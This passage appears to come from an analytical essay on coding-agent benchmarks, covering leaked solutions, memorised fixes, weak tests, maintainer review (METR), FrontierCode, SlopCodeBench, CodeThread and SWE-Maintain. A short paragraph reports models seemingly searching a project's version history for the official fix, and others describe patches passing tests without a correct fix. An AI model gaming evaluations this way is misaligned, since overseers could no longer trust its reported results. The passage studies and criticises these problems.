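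Real agents lie somewhere in between. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding work beyond fixing issues, reports that scores drop by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for business software, leaves out pass@k because engineers want an agent that works when they ask, rather than after repeated attempts.

Differences between runs also make small gaps between published scores hard to interpret. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results*, their analysis shows that it takes about 9 runs per task to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain.

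Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On most tasks, a model passed either all five times or not at all. GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run, but on 19 tasks all five of its patches failed. This limits how much retrying can help, because another attempt may repeat the same mistake.

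The failed patches for a task resembled one another far more than they resembled patches for other tasks, and Mehta concludes from this that the models kept misreading the issue in the same way. But patches for the same task usually edit the same few functions, so they would look alike even if they were wrong for different reasons. Comparing the failed patches with passing patches for the same tasks would be fairer. Some of the eight tasks that no model solved may also have faulty tests that reject correct patches, like those OpenAI found.

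An agent can also pass every time by repeating the same mistake. For example, Django's original test accepts patches that fail on numeric passwords, so an agent that wrote such a patch on all five runs would get a perfect pass^5 for the task. The score measures how reliably an agent passes the tests, and it shows how reliably the agent writes correct code only if the tests reject incorrect patches.

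In another experiment, Mehta applied the gold patch in advance and then gave the agents the original bug report. Every model still edited the code in 60% to 90% of its runs. If a task's tests already pass, as they may in requests-1724, an agent that makes an unnecessary edit will pass without solving anything, as long as the edit breaks nothing the tests check.

### Solutions in the text of the issue

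People who report bugs often suggest a fix, and sometimes include the exact code. A model that copies the code may submit a perfectly sound patch, but the pass says little about whether it could have found the fix itself. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, looked for such cases among 251 passing patches by SWE-agent with GPT-4. Three of the researchers compared each patch with the gold patch and the issue. Aleithan's master's thesis (2025), which has the same title, gives revised figures for the same 251 patches:

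| Judgement | 2024 preprint | 2025 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Solution given or hinted at in the issue or comments | 82 (32.7%) | 84 (33.5%) |
| Incorrect fix | 32 (12.7%) | 19 (7.6%) |
| Incomplete fix | 37 (14.7%) | 33 (13.1%) |
| Different file or function changed | 9 (3.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |
| None of these problems | 91 (36.3%) | 105 (41.8%) |

The number of leaked solutions hardly changed, but the number of incorrect fixes fell by two fifths. It is evidently harder to judge whether a patch is wrong than to spot a solution in the text.

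One example of an incorrect fix, which appears in both versions, looks doubtful. The task was to let programs iterate over a Django `OrderedSet` in reverse. Aleithan and colleagues object that the gold patch reverses the whole dictionary inside the set, while the model's patch reverses only its keys. But iterating over a Python dictionary in either direction produces its keys, so the two patches should behave identically. A patch that changes a different file from the gold patch isn't necessarily wrong either, as the Requests example showed.

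The preprint's abstract reports that the agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97% after the suspicious patches were removed, but the body gives 5.49%. The two results differ because they start from different counts of passes. The agent's published score included 286 passes, but the researchers could confirm from the logs that all tests had passed for only 251. Subtracting the 160 suspicious patches from 286 leaves 126, or 5.49% of the 2,294 tasks, and subtracting them from 251 leaves 91, or 3.97%. The thesis's figure of 4.58% also starts from 251 passes, so a like-for-like comparison would be with 10.9%, which is still a fall of more than half.

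Even that comparison treats every pass on an issue with a leaked solution as undeserved. In the thesis, Aleithan tested this assumption with another agent, AutoCodeRover, and GPT-4o. Of the 94 issues this agent had solved, 64 contained a solution or a hint. Aleithan removed that text and ran the agent again. It still solved 39 of the 64, so most of these passes did not depend on the leak.

The other 25 don't all show dependence on it, because agents often fail on a second run of a task they have solved before. The thesis reports no rerun with the original text, which would have shown how many failures to expect by chance. Of the 16 issues that had contained a complete solution, the agent still solved 11 after the solution was removed. If anything, this suggests that complete solutions were not especially useful, although the thesis cites this result as evidence that they were.

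### Fixes from memory or from the project's history

Even when the solution is removed from an issue, a model may have memorized it during training. More than 94% of SWE-bench's issues predate the training cut-offs of the models that Aleithan and colleagues studied, so those models could have been trained on the human fixes. Gemini 3 Flash's recall of a Django fix shows that models can memorize such fixes precisely.

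To measure the effect, the researchers collected issues from after the cut-offs and removed those that contained solutions. AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o scored 18.83% on the original benchmark but 3.83% on the new issues. SWE-agent with GPT-4 scored 0.55% according to the preprint and 1.99% according to the thesis.

Memory is only one possible reason for these drops. The new issues could also be harder, and the preprint's set leaves out Django, one of the projects that contributed most to the original benchmark. The thesis describes a consistent drop across all models, though GPT-3.5 with a keyword search did better on the new issues, scoring 0.55% in the preprint and 1.99% in the thesis, up from 0.17% on the old ones. At scores this low, solving a few more or fewer tasks makes a large relative difference. A better test would match old and new issues from the same projects by difficulty and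 check whether models' scores drop more on the new ones than human programmers' scores do.

An agent may also find the fix in the project's files. Programmers usually store a project with its version history, which records every change. If a benchmark's copy includes changes from after the issue, the agent can read the human fix with a single command. Epoch AI deletes the later history for this reason, and 1Password's researchers had to discard attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

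A lookup of this kind leaves a command in the trajectory, so a reviewer can find it and discount the pass. A model that memorized the fix in training can open the right file, make the edit and run the tests without leaving such a trace, and AgentLens may well rate that run as Ideal.

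## Correct patches that ignore a project's conventions

A patch can remove the cause of a bug and behave correctly on every input, yet still be unwelcome because it ignores the project's conventions. Some conventions concern only appearance, such as maximum line length. Others determine which part of the program does a particular job, and ignoring these can cause problems when the software changes.

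### How a correct patch can cost something later

Suppose an online shop stores prices in cents and converts typed prices with a shared function called `parse_price`. An agent has to add a feature that imports prices from a spreadsheet. It doesn't look for the shared function and writes the conversion again:

```python
def parse_price(text):                        # the shop's shared function
    return round(float(text.strip()) * 100)

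def import_row(row):                          # the agent's addition
    return round(float(row["price"].strip()) * 100)
```

Both functions work, so no test of the current behaviour will fail because of the second one. A year later the shop opens in Germany, where people write 12,50 for 12.50, and a maintainer changes `parse_price` to accept commas. The spreadsheet import still crashes on them. To prevent that, the maintainer would have needed to know about the second copy of the conversion, which has a different name.

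A patch can also put code in the wrong layer. Many programs keep calculation separate from display. If an agent rounds discounts in the code for the web page instead of in the function that calculates them, the page shows the right amounts, but if someone later adds emailed invoices, those show unrounded amounts. The human-written fix for Unicode method names in Requests had a similar weakness, because programs that called `prepare_request` directly bypassed it.

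An edit that bypasses a shared check can do more damage. Suppose a shop's code saves every order through `save_order`, which checks the address before writing to the database. An agent adds code that checks the address itself and then writes to the database directly. The shop later adds a fraud check to `save_order`, but orders saved by the agent's code skip it. Nothing crashes, so the shop may not notice for months.

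Finally, a patch can add another condition to a function that already handles many cases. The next person to edit that function has to work out how the new condition combines with the old ones.

These problems arise only if someone later makes the relevant change. If the shop never accepts commas, the second copy of the conversion does no harm. The copy could even help if the spreadsheets need their own format and a change to the shared function would have broken the import.

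### Counting the paths through a function

*Cyclomatic complexity* puts a number on how many cases a function handles. It counts the independent paths through the code. If you draw a function as a graph, with *N* blocks of code joined by *E* possible steps from one block to another, its complexity is

*E* − *N* + 2.

A function with a single `if` has three blocks (the condition, the code that depends on it and the code that follows) and three steps between them, so its complexity is 2. You can get the same number by counting the decisions and adding one. Many tools also count each `and` and `or` as a decision, so one new line, such as `if a and b:`, can add two.

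Jimenez and colleagues used this measure to compare two patches for requests-4356, a task about a misleading error that Requests gave when a proxy server's address was malformed. Claude 2's patch was shorter, with 6 lines in one file compared to the gold patch's 11 lines in two. But it added a condition to `HTTPAdapter`, a complicated and widely used class, and the researchers report that this raised the complexity from 3 to 5. The gold patch put its check in a simpler function, `get_connection`, and defined a new error type, `InvalidProxyURL`.

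The example shows that a shorter patch isn't necessarily simpler, but the complexity scores are weaker evidence than they seem. A score of 3 is far too low for the whole class, so it presumably belongs to one method. The gold patch also adds a condition to `get_connection`, a method of the same class. A complexity of 5 is also modest, since anything below 10 is usually considered low risk. The gold patch's main advantage is probably the new error type, because a program can recognise it and tell its user to correct the proxy setting.

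Cyclomatic complexity also cannot detect the other problems described above. The complexity of the agent's `import_row` is 1, and would still be 1 if it called `parse_price`.

### How often agents write code that already exists

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found this pattern in real pull requests. Across 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects, agents' changes were similar in complexity to humans'. To look for duplicates, the researchers took 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, and used a language model to represent what each function does as a list of numbers. They then scored each pull request by the similarity of the closest match between a new function and an existing one. They tried to exclude functions that the pull request had only moved or renamed.

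The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for humans. The difference is large, but it comes from a single project, and a similar function isn't always a needless copy. A pull request that adds more functions also has more chances of a close match, and the researchers don't report adjusting for that.

They also ran the reviewers' comments on the larger collection through an emotion classifier. Comments on agents' work contained less anger and disgust than comments on humans' work, and Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. The data can't establish this, because reviewers may see no point in being annoyed with an agent, and nobody checked whether they had noticed the duplicates.

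*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a controlled experiment to examine how duplicate code arises. Its benchmark, RepoReuse, has 75 chains of five tasks each, built from five Python libraries. Whatever the agent writes for one task stays in the project for the next. A reference solution, written by GPT-5.6 Sol, calls functions from the library and from earlier tasks. The researchers record how many of the corresponding functions the agent also calls, and whether it read them first.

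Four models each ran with two scaffolds. The best combination called 75.7% of the library functions and 86.4% of its own earlier ones. The lowest figures were 48.9% and 67.0%. Agents read nearly all of their own earlier code in every task, so they had seen the functions of their own that they didn't reuse, and wrote something else instead.

Ma and colleagues count a function as duplicated if the agent doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that the uncalled function relies on. The share of chains with at least one duplicate rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed. The paper presents this as a problem that worsens over time, but the measure cannot fall, because a chain with one duplicate counts as duplicated from then on. If agents created duplicates in a steady 13.8% of tasks, independently of one another,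 52% of chains would contain one after five tasks. The figures therefore show that duplicates accumulate, but not that agents become more likely to write them. The drop in the share of their own earlier functions that agents called, from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth, is better evidence of a decline.

The researchers then varied what one model, Qwen3.7-plus, was told about its earlier work:

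| Information given to the model | Own earlier functions called | Relevant library functions read | Tests passed | Chains with a duplicate after five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 55.5% | 72.4% | 89.3% |
| List of functions and what they do | 67.8% | 35.1% | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 38.5% | 70.2% | 94.7% |

The list more than doubled reuse, while the full source code didn't increase it. But the list, unlike the source code, came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain the difference. Either way, all three conditions would score about the same on a benchmark that records only test results.

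RepoReuse has no human baseline, and its reference solutions come from a model that the researchers told to reuse particular functions. An agent may have had a good reason to call something else. Many of the agents' solutions also failed tests, so these rates include incorrect patches.

Agents also seem less likely than human developers to reorganise a project. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), a research roadmap, cites an analysis of 15,451 refactorings (edits that restructure code without changing what it does). In that analysis, agents mostly renamed variables and updated types, and they made fewer changes to a program's overall design than human developers did.

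### Asking maintainers whether they would merge

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers, who decide what enters their projects, reviewed AI-written patches. Two were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx and one was from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR's counts of passing patches add up to only 265, so the maintainers probably also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, as a side check.

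The maintainers saw each patch as a pull request in a private copy of their project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. METR didn't tell them whether a human or a model had written the patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason. They didn't have the project's automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests, both of which favoured the models.

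The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches without being told which patches were gold. They approved 68% of them, although the projects had merged every one years earlier. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points lower than the test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

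Together, these two gaps imply that the models' patches passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers approved them on about 23%. So the maintainers approved about 39% of the passing patches, compared with 68% of the gold patches. After the adjustment, about 42% of the passing patches count as unacceptable, somewhat less than the "roughly half" in METR's summary.

The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 gold patches. With a sample that small, their true approval rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would make the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. METR's published margin of error does not include this uncertainty. The gap also differed between projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell whether its larger gap reflects the project's standards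 or that reviewer's strictness.

METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. In the side check, the maintainers approved such a patch for only 1 of 27 tasks, but OpenAI's audit of frequently failed tasks found far more tests that reject correct patches. If METR's assumption is too harsh on the models, the true gap is smaller.

### Bad style and broken function

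Only some of the rejections had anything to do with conventions. METR asked the maintainers to choose between three reasons:

- *Core functionality*: the patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs.
- *Breaks other code*: the patch damages something else in the project.
- *Code quality*: the patch is verbose, for example, or departs from the project's standards.

Patches in the first two groups are wrong in the same way as those that stronger tests expose. The patches rejected for code quality are the only ones that may well be correct. METR's text gives no percentages for each group, but The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

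Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong, and SWE-ABS rejected 20%. If the same range applied here, wrong patches would account for up to half of METR's 42%, and code quality for the rest. This is a rough guess, because those estimates come from other agents and more projects, and a maintainer can mistake an unfamiliar fix for a broken one.

The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers found more functional errors among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was considerably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. A model's test score can therefore rise while the quality of its passing patches falls, or the reverse.

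### The same models on a scale of time

METR also converted the results into time horizons:

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR describes the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as roughly a sevenfold overstatement of its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The ratio looks more dramatic than a 24-point gap because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so lowering the whole curve moves the 50% crossing to much shorter tasks. SWE-bench Verified also contains few very short or very long tasks, and METR had to extend its curves beyond the data to find some of these crossings. It trusts the finding that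 tests overstate the time horizon by a lot, but not the exact figures.

It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. The models' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly under maintainer review than on the tests, but this difference is only weakly significant. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best available at their release.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after the first review. METR thinks better prompts would likely resolve many of the code quality problems. The study also used only one scaffold, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, has argued that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double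 every three to six months. That would be reassuring if acceptance by maintainers improved as fast as test scores, but METR's data are inconclusive on this.

Acceptance rates look better when people stay involved. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Anthropic's agent Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of those needed no further changes, which is 46% of the total. But developers could discard bad patches before submitting anything, and they often used the agent for documentation, tests and refactoring, so the 46% doesn't measure how well the agent would fix a set of bugs alone.

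### A benchmark that grades conventions

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to judge patches as a project's maintainers would. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and Cognition says each task took them more than 40 hours. The prompt briefly describes the job and includes the project's general guidelines on testing, automatic checks and style.

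| Criterion | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| The patch does what the task requires | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to the names used in the patch |
| Nothing else breaks, and the build and style checks succeed | Commands that must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | The tests must fail on the original code |
| The patch changes only what it needs to | Limits on its size and on the files it may edit |
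| The code follows the project's conventions and is readable | A language model compares the patch with a written criterion |

The adaptable tests keep a correct patch from failing because of a function name, as could happen in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers mark some criteria as *blockers*, meaning they would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

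One published task shows a convention at work. In jsonschema, a program written in C++, the agent has to create a function `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning. A warning may run over several lines, and one of the blockers concerns how the code prints them:

```cpp
// what the maintainer requires
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// what Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote
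LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

`LOG_WARNING()` prints to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages, so both versions produce identical output. But if the project later sends warnings to a file, the model's version will send only the first line of each warning there. This is a milder case of the same problem as the bypassed check in the online shop.

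The model's choice is defensible because it relied on behaviour the maintainer had promised: the task description requires that warnings "are always printed to standard error". A reviewer could reasonably ask for the change, but making it a blocker gives a program that works exactly as requested the same score as one that doesn't compile.

The current version is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026). It has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. On the previous version, 1.1, the same three models scored 54.6%, 53.3% and 47.6%.

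The share of patches that a maintainer would merge is at least as high as these scores, and may be a good deal higher, because an acceptable patch can lose points for minor faults. The scores also measure more than adherence to conventions, since a patch that doesn't work also scores zero. Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the prompt doesn't mention, which is a matter of correctness rather than convention.

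Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a coding agent and trains its own software-engineering models. It gains if customers believe that rival benchmarks are unreliable and that good engineering needs more than a strong general model. However, SWE-2, which seems from its name to be one of Cognition's own models, fell from 50.0% on version 1.1 to 23.9% on the new version.

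Outsiders can't easily check FrontierCode, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Lu and colleagues also give two versions of their main accuracy claim. They say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false passes than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it has 81% fewer misclassifications, counting both false passes and false failures, than "other leading benchmarks". Epoch AI labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

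### Knowledge or taste

Conventions are worth taking seriously because they reflect what maintainers have learned about how their software changes. A rule that all warnings go through one function can seem needlessly strict until someone has to redirect them. In scikit-learn, the value of using `check_X_y` became clear only when NumPy changed. A newcomer, human or machine, can't infer this kind of benefit from the code alone, and a test written on the day of the fix can't measure it.

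Much of what reviewers demand is arguably taste. METR's maintainers asked for changes to a third of the gold patches, which their own projects had already accepted. If experts disagree about code that has been in use for years, a rejection for poor quality is weak evidence that a patch will cause trouble.

The 68% is an imperfect measure of disagreement, though. The two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches, so METR can't report how often two people disagree about the same one. Standards may also have risen since the projects merged the gold patches. On average, the maintainers rated the gold patches 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of their objections were probably small.

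Telling agents a project's rules helps, but a list covers only what its author thought to include. This weakens the sceptic's other argument, that agents break rules mainly because nobody has told them the rules. A formatting program can settle line length without judgement, and Ma and colleagues' list of functions greatly increased reuse. But when Qwen3.7-plus had the list of its own functions, it read fewer of the library's functions and reused fewer of them, 50.5% instead of 58.9%. FrontierCode gives agents each project's written guidelines, but those for the jsonschema task don't cover how to print a two-line warning.

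Both sides are right about some conventions. A practical way to tell which is right in a given case is to ask what later change would cause trouble only for the unconventional version. For the copied price conversion, that change would be a new way of writing prices, and for the two-line warning, it would be adding a log file. It is hard to name such a change for the separate variable that Django's maintainers preferred for a button, so the argument there comes down to which version is easier to read. The answer is still a guess about the future, and the reason for a convention can disappear, as the reason for `builtin_str` did when Requests dropped Python 2.

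## What happens when the next change arrives

SWE-bench cannot show whether a passing patch will hold up when the code has to change again, because it resets the project to the human developers' code before every task, so agents never build on their own earlier patches. To test this, researchers have to leave the patch in place, ask for another change and see how well the next programmer can make it.

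Several newer benchmarks change the requirements. *SWE-EVO* (2025) takes its tasks from the release notes of open-source projects, and an agent has to make all the changes for a new version. It tests only the final result, so it can't show whether an early edit made a later one harder. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the requirements arrive in stages, and at every stage the program must still meet the earlier ones. But a failure at a late stage could mean either that the agent's earlier code was poor or that the late stage is difficult. To tell these apart, researchers have to give the same agent the same task twice, starting from different code each time.

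### Programs that agents write and then extend

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a program from scratch and then extends it several times. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and its files from earlier checkpoints, but no record of its earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The specification describes only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent has to design the internal structure itself.

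One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. At first it only has to find text in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searching by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every function will have a lot to rewrite at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

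None of the 15 models in the paper solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests for the current checkpoint 28.1% of the time, but only 14.8% of its checkpoints also passed every test from the earlier ones. So nearly half of the checkpoints that passed their own tests failed an earlier one, either because the agent had never got that part right or because it had since broken it. Snorkel AI, one of the project's funders, has a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* that lists newer models, but the best strict score there is only 16.3%, by GPT-6 Astra.

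Results also get worse as a problem goes on. The share of checkpoints that passed their core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Orlanski and colleagues cite a similar fall in pass rates, from 80% to 38%, on EvoClaw, a benchmark that chains agents' work across 98 development milestones. But the later checkpoints may be harder. Agents in SlopCodeBench never start halfway through a problem from well-designed code, so the benchmark can't show how much of the decline comes from their earlier choices.

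### How untidy the programs became

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the form of the code, separately from whether it worked. Their first measure, *structural erosion*, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complicated functions. Each function *f* has a mass,

mass(*f*) = *C*(*f*) × √*L*(*f*),

where *C* is its cyclomatic complexity and *L* is its number of lines. Erosion is the total mass of the functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

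Suppose a program has three functions, with complexities of 3, 4 and 12 and lengths of 16, 25 and 64 lines. Their masses are 12, 20 and 96. Only the third function is above the complexity limit, so erosion is 96/128, or 0.75. If its complexity were 10, erosion would be 0. In a small program, one extra `if` can therefore change the score a lot.

The second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as rebuilding a list when Python has a function for filtering it.

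Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had grown to 240 lines. The agent had dropped the standard tool and written two nearly identical branches by hand for each of seven options. Jimenez and colleagues noticed the same "primitive" style in 2023.

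For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects on GitHub:

| | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Verbosity rose over time | 75.5% | 68% |

The agents' code scores about twice as badly on both measures, though human projects also tend to become more verbose. The comparison is loose because no human wrote the same programs. The agents' programs were new, while many of the human projects are large and have had years of maintenance. The researchers also chose which wasteful patterns to look for based on habits they had seen in agents, so they may have missed bad habits more typical of humans.

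The paper adds that agents' code erodes five times as fast per step as code in human projects. But an agent's step is a whole new set of features, while a step in a human project is the work done between two sampled commits, which could be almost any amount.

A high verbosity or erosion score isn't always a fault. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate copy of similar code for each family of models. Scikit-learn has a higher erosion score than the average human project.

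### Whether tidier programs passed more tests

Erosion at one checkpoint hardly predicts failure at the next, as it should if untidy code caused the later failures. In the appendix, erosion has a correlation of −0.018 with the next checkpoint's pass rate and 0.167 with its cost. Program length predicts both better, with correlations of −0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for the cost.

An experiment with prompts points the same way. Orlanski and colleagues told three models to avoid heavy nesting, oversized functions, trivial wrappers and similar faults. The table shows each model's results without and with these instructions:

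| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Passed current tests | Also passed earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 26.0% → 23.5% | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 23.5% → 25.5% | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 28.1% → 24.0% | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The code became much tidier, but the models didn't solve more checkpoints overall, and GPT-5.5 solved clearly fewer. The instructions may have done harm, which would hide any benefit from the tidier code. For example, they warned against "extra defensive checks", and an agent that follows this too strictly may leave out checks that the hidden tests require.

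### The same issue on human and agent code

CodeThread, a method from *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026), supplies the comparison that SlopCodeBench lacks. It turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps:

1. The researchers empty the functions involved in the task, leaving only their names and arguments. An agent fills them in again from a description. Its version must pass all the pass-to-pass tests but still fail the fail-to-pass tests, so that the original issue remains unsolved.
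2. The same model tries to resolve the original issue twice, once starting from its own version of the functions and once from the human version.

Patel and colleagues ran four models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two other benchmarks. All four models completed the first step for 406 of the tasks. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of resolved issues:

| Model | Starting from human code | Starting from its own code | Difference |
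|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 | 191 | −6.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −9.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −6.2 points |

The average drop is 5.5 points. The abstract's "up to 13.1%" is GLM 4.7's drop on SWE-Bench Pro, the largest for any model on any one benchmark. Chance plays a large part in individual results, because each model had only one attempt from each starting point. Across all tasks, 454 pairs of attempts had different outcomes. The attempt that started from the human code succeeded in about 292 of these pairs, and the attempt that started from the agent's code succeeded in about 162, which is too large a difference to be chance alone.

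The researchers then looked for features that predicted which version would do better. Cyclomatic complexity, length and two other standard measures of the agent's first patch had no predictive value. But if the patch had changed how the code checks its input or handles errors, the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high. For example, the human version might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version silently continues with `None`.

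Code that returns `None` instead of raising an error behaves differently, so the two versions that Patel and colleagues call "functionally equivalent" are equivalent only on the tests. The paper presents this finding as a difference in maintainability, but it concerns hidden behaviour rather than the form of the code. The difference in behaviour also explains only part of the gap. A language model that examined the failures traced about a fifth of them to a change of this kind, and the cause of most of the others is unknown.

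The agent's behaviour isn't necessarily wrong. As with the differences that PatchDiff found, the task description may not have specified what should happen when a value is missing. The tests for the second step come from a project built on the human version, so they may depend on choices that the agent couldn't have known about.

The design favours the human code in two other ways. The first step discards any version in which the agent happened to avoid the original bug, and those may be some of its best. A model may also remember the human fix from training, and that fix will suit the human code better than the model's own. Memory is probably not the main reason for the gap, though, because the average drop was larger on the newer SWE-Bench Pro (6.8 points) than on SWE-bench Verified (3.8 points), where OpenAI found that models remembered solutions.

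### When the earlier work already fails its tests

SWE-Maintain, the benchmark in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), lets an agent continue even if its first patch fails, unlike CodeThread. It has 100 sequences of three real changes each, from 50 mostly small Python projects. The agent attempts the second and third changes twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from its own. The agent never sees the tests. The researchers checked that the developers' own patches pass all the accumulated tests, apart from a few that a later change had made obsolete.

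Five agents, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of results. The agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code than in the other attempt of each pair (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). For the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

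Pan and colleagues wanted to know whether the agents' code was harder to work with or simply wrong. They therefore separated the cases in which the agent's starting code already failed an earlier test from those in which it passed them all:

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | New task solved (own code minus developers') | New task solved and all earlier tests passed (developers' / own code) |
|---|---|---|---|
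| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% / 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% / 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% / 19.6% |

The researchers conclude that the harm comes mainly from tests left failing, and that agents' code is as good a starting point as the developers' if it passes the earlier tests. None of the six properties of the earlier changes they examined, including size and complexity, predicted when an agent's own code would hinder it.

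The two figures in the last column for code that already fails should be read with care. An agent that inherits a failure scores only if it repairs that failure without being told about it. The 1.9% shows that this almost never happens, but the size of the gap is largely due to the scoring rule. The column for the new task alone is a fairer measure of how much the earlier code hinders the agent.

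The inherited failures also vary. In 28% of cases the agent had produced no valid change, so a later task might extend a feature that didn't exist. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched interfaces, which may just mean that the agent chose a different name than the developers did. In 38% the code ran but gave wrong results, and these cases are the most similar to a wrong patch that passes weak tests. In these cases, the agents' success rate on the new task was 4.4 percentage points lower when they started from their own code, with an interval of 1.0 to 7.7.

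When all earlier tests passed, the corresponding drop was 1.4 points, with an interval from a drop of 4.0 to a gain of 1.1. The two intervals overlap, so the results suggest but don't establish that wrong behaviour hinders the next task more than poor form does. The test of the six properties is also weak, because it rests on only 36 cases in which an agent failed on its own code and succeeded on the developers' code.

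### How a mistake spreads, and a doubtful example

One case from SWE-Maintain shows how an agent can spread its own mistake. The project, python_unidiff, reads files that list changes to code. Claude Code had to add a function that accepts such a list as text. The developer made the text behave like an open file. The agent split the text into lines instead, which removed the line endings, and its patch failed the hidden tests.

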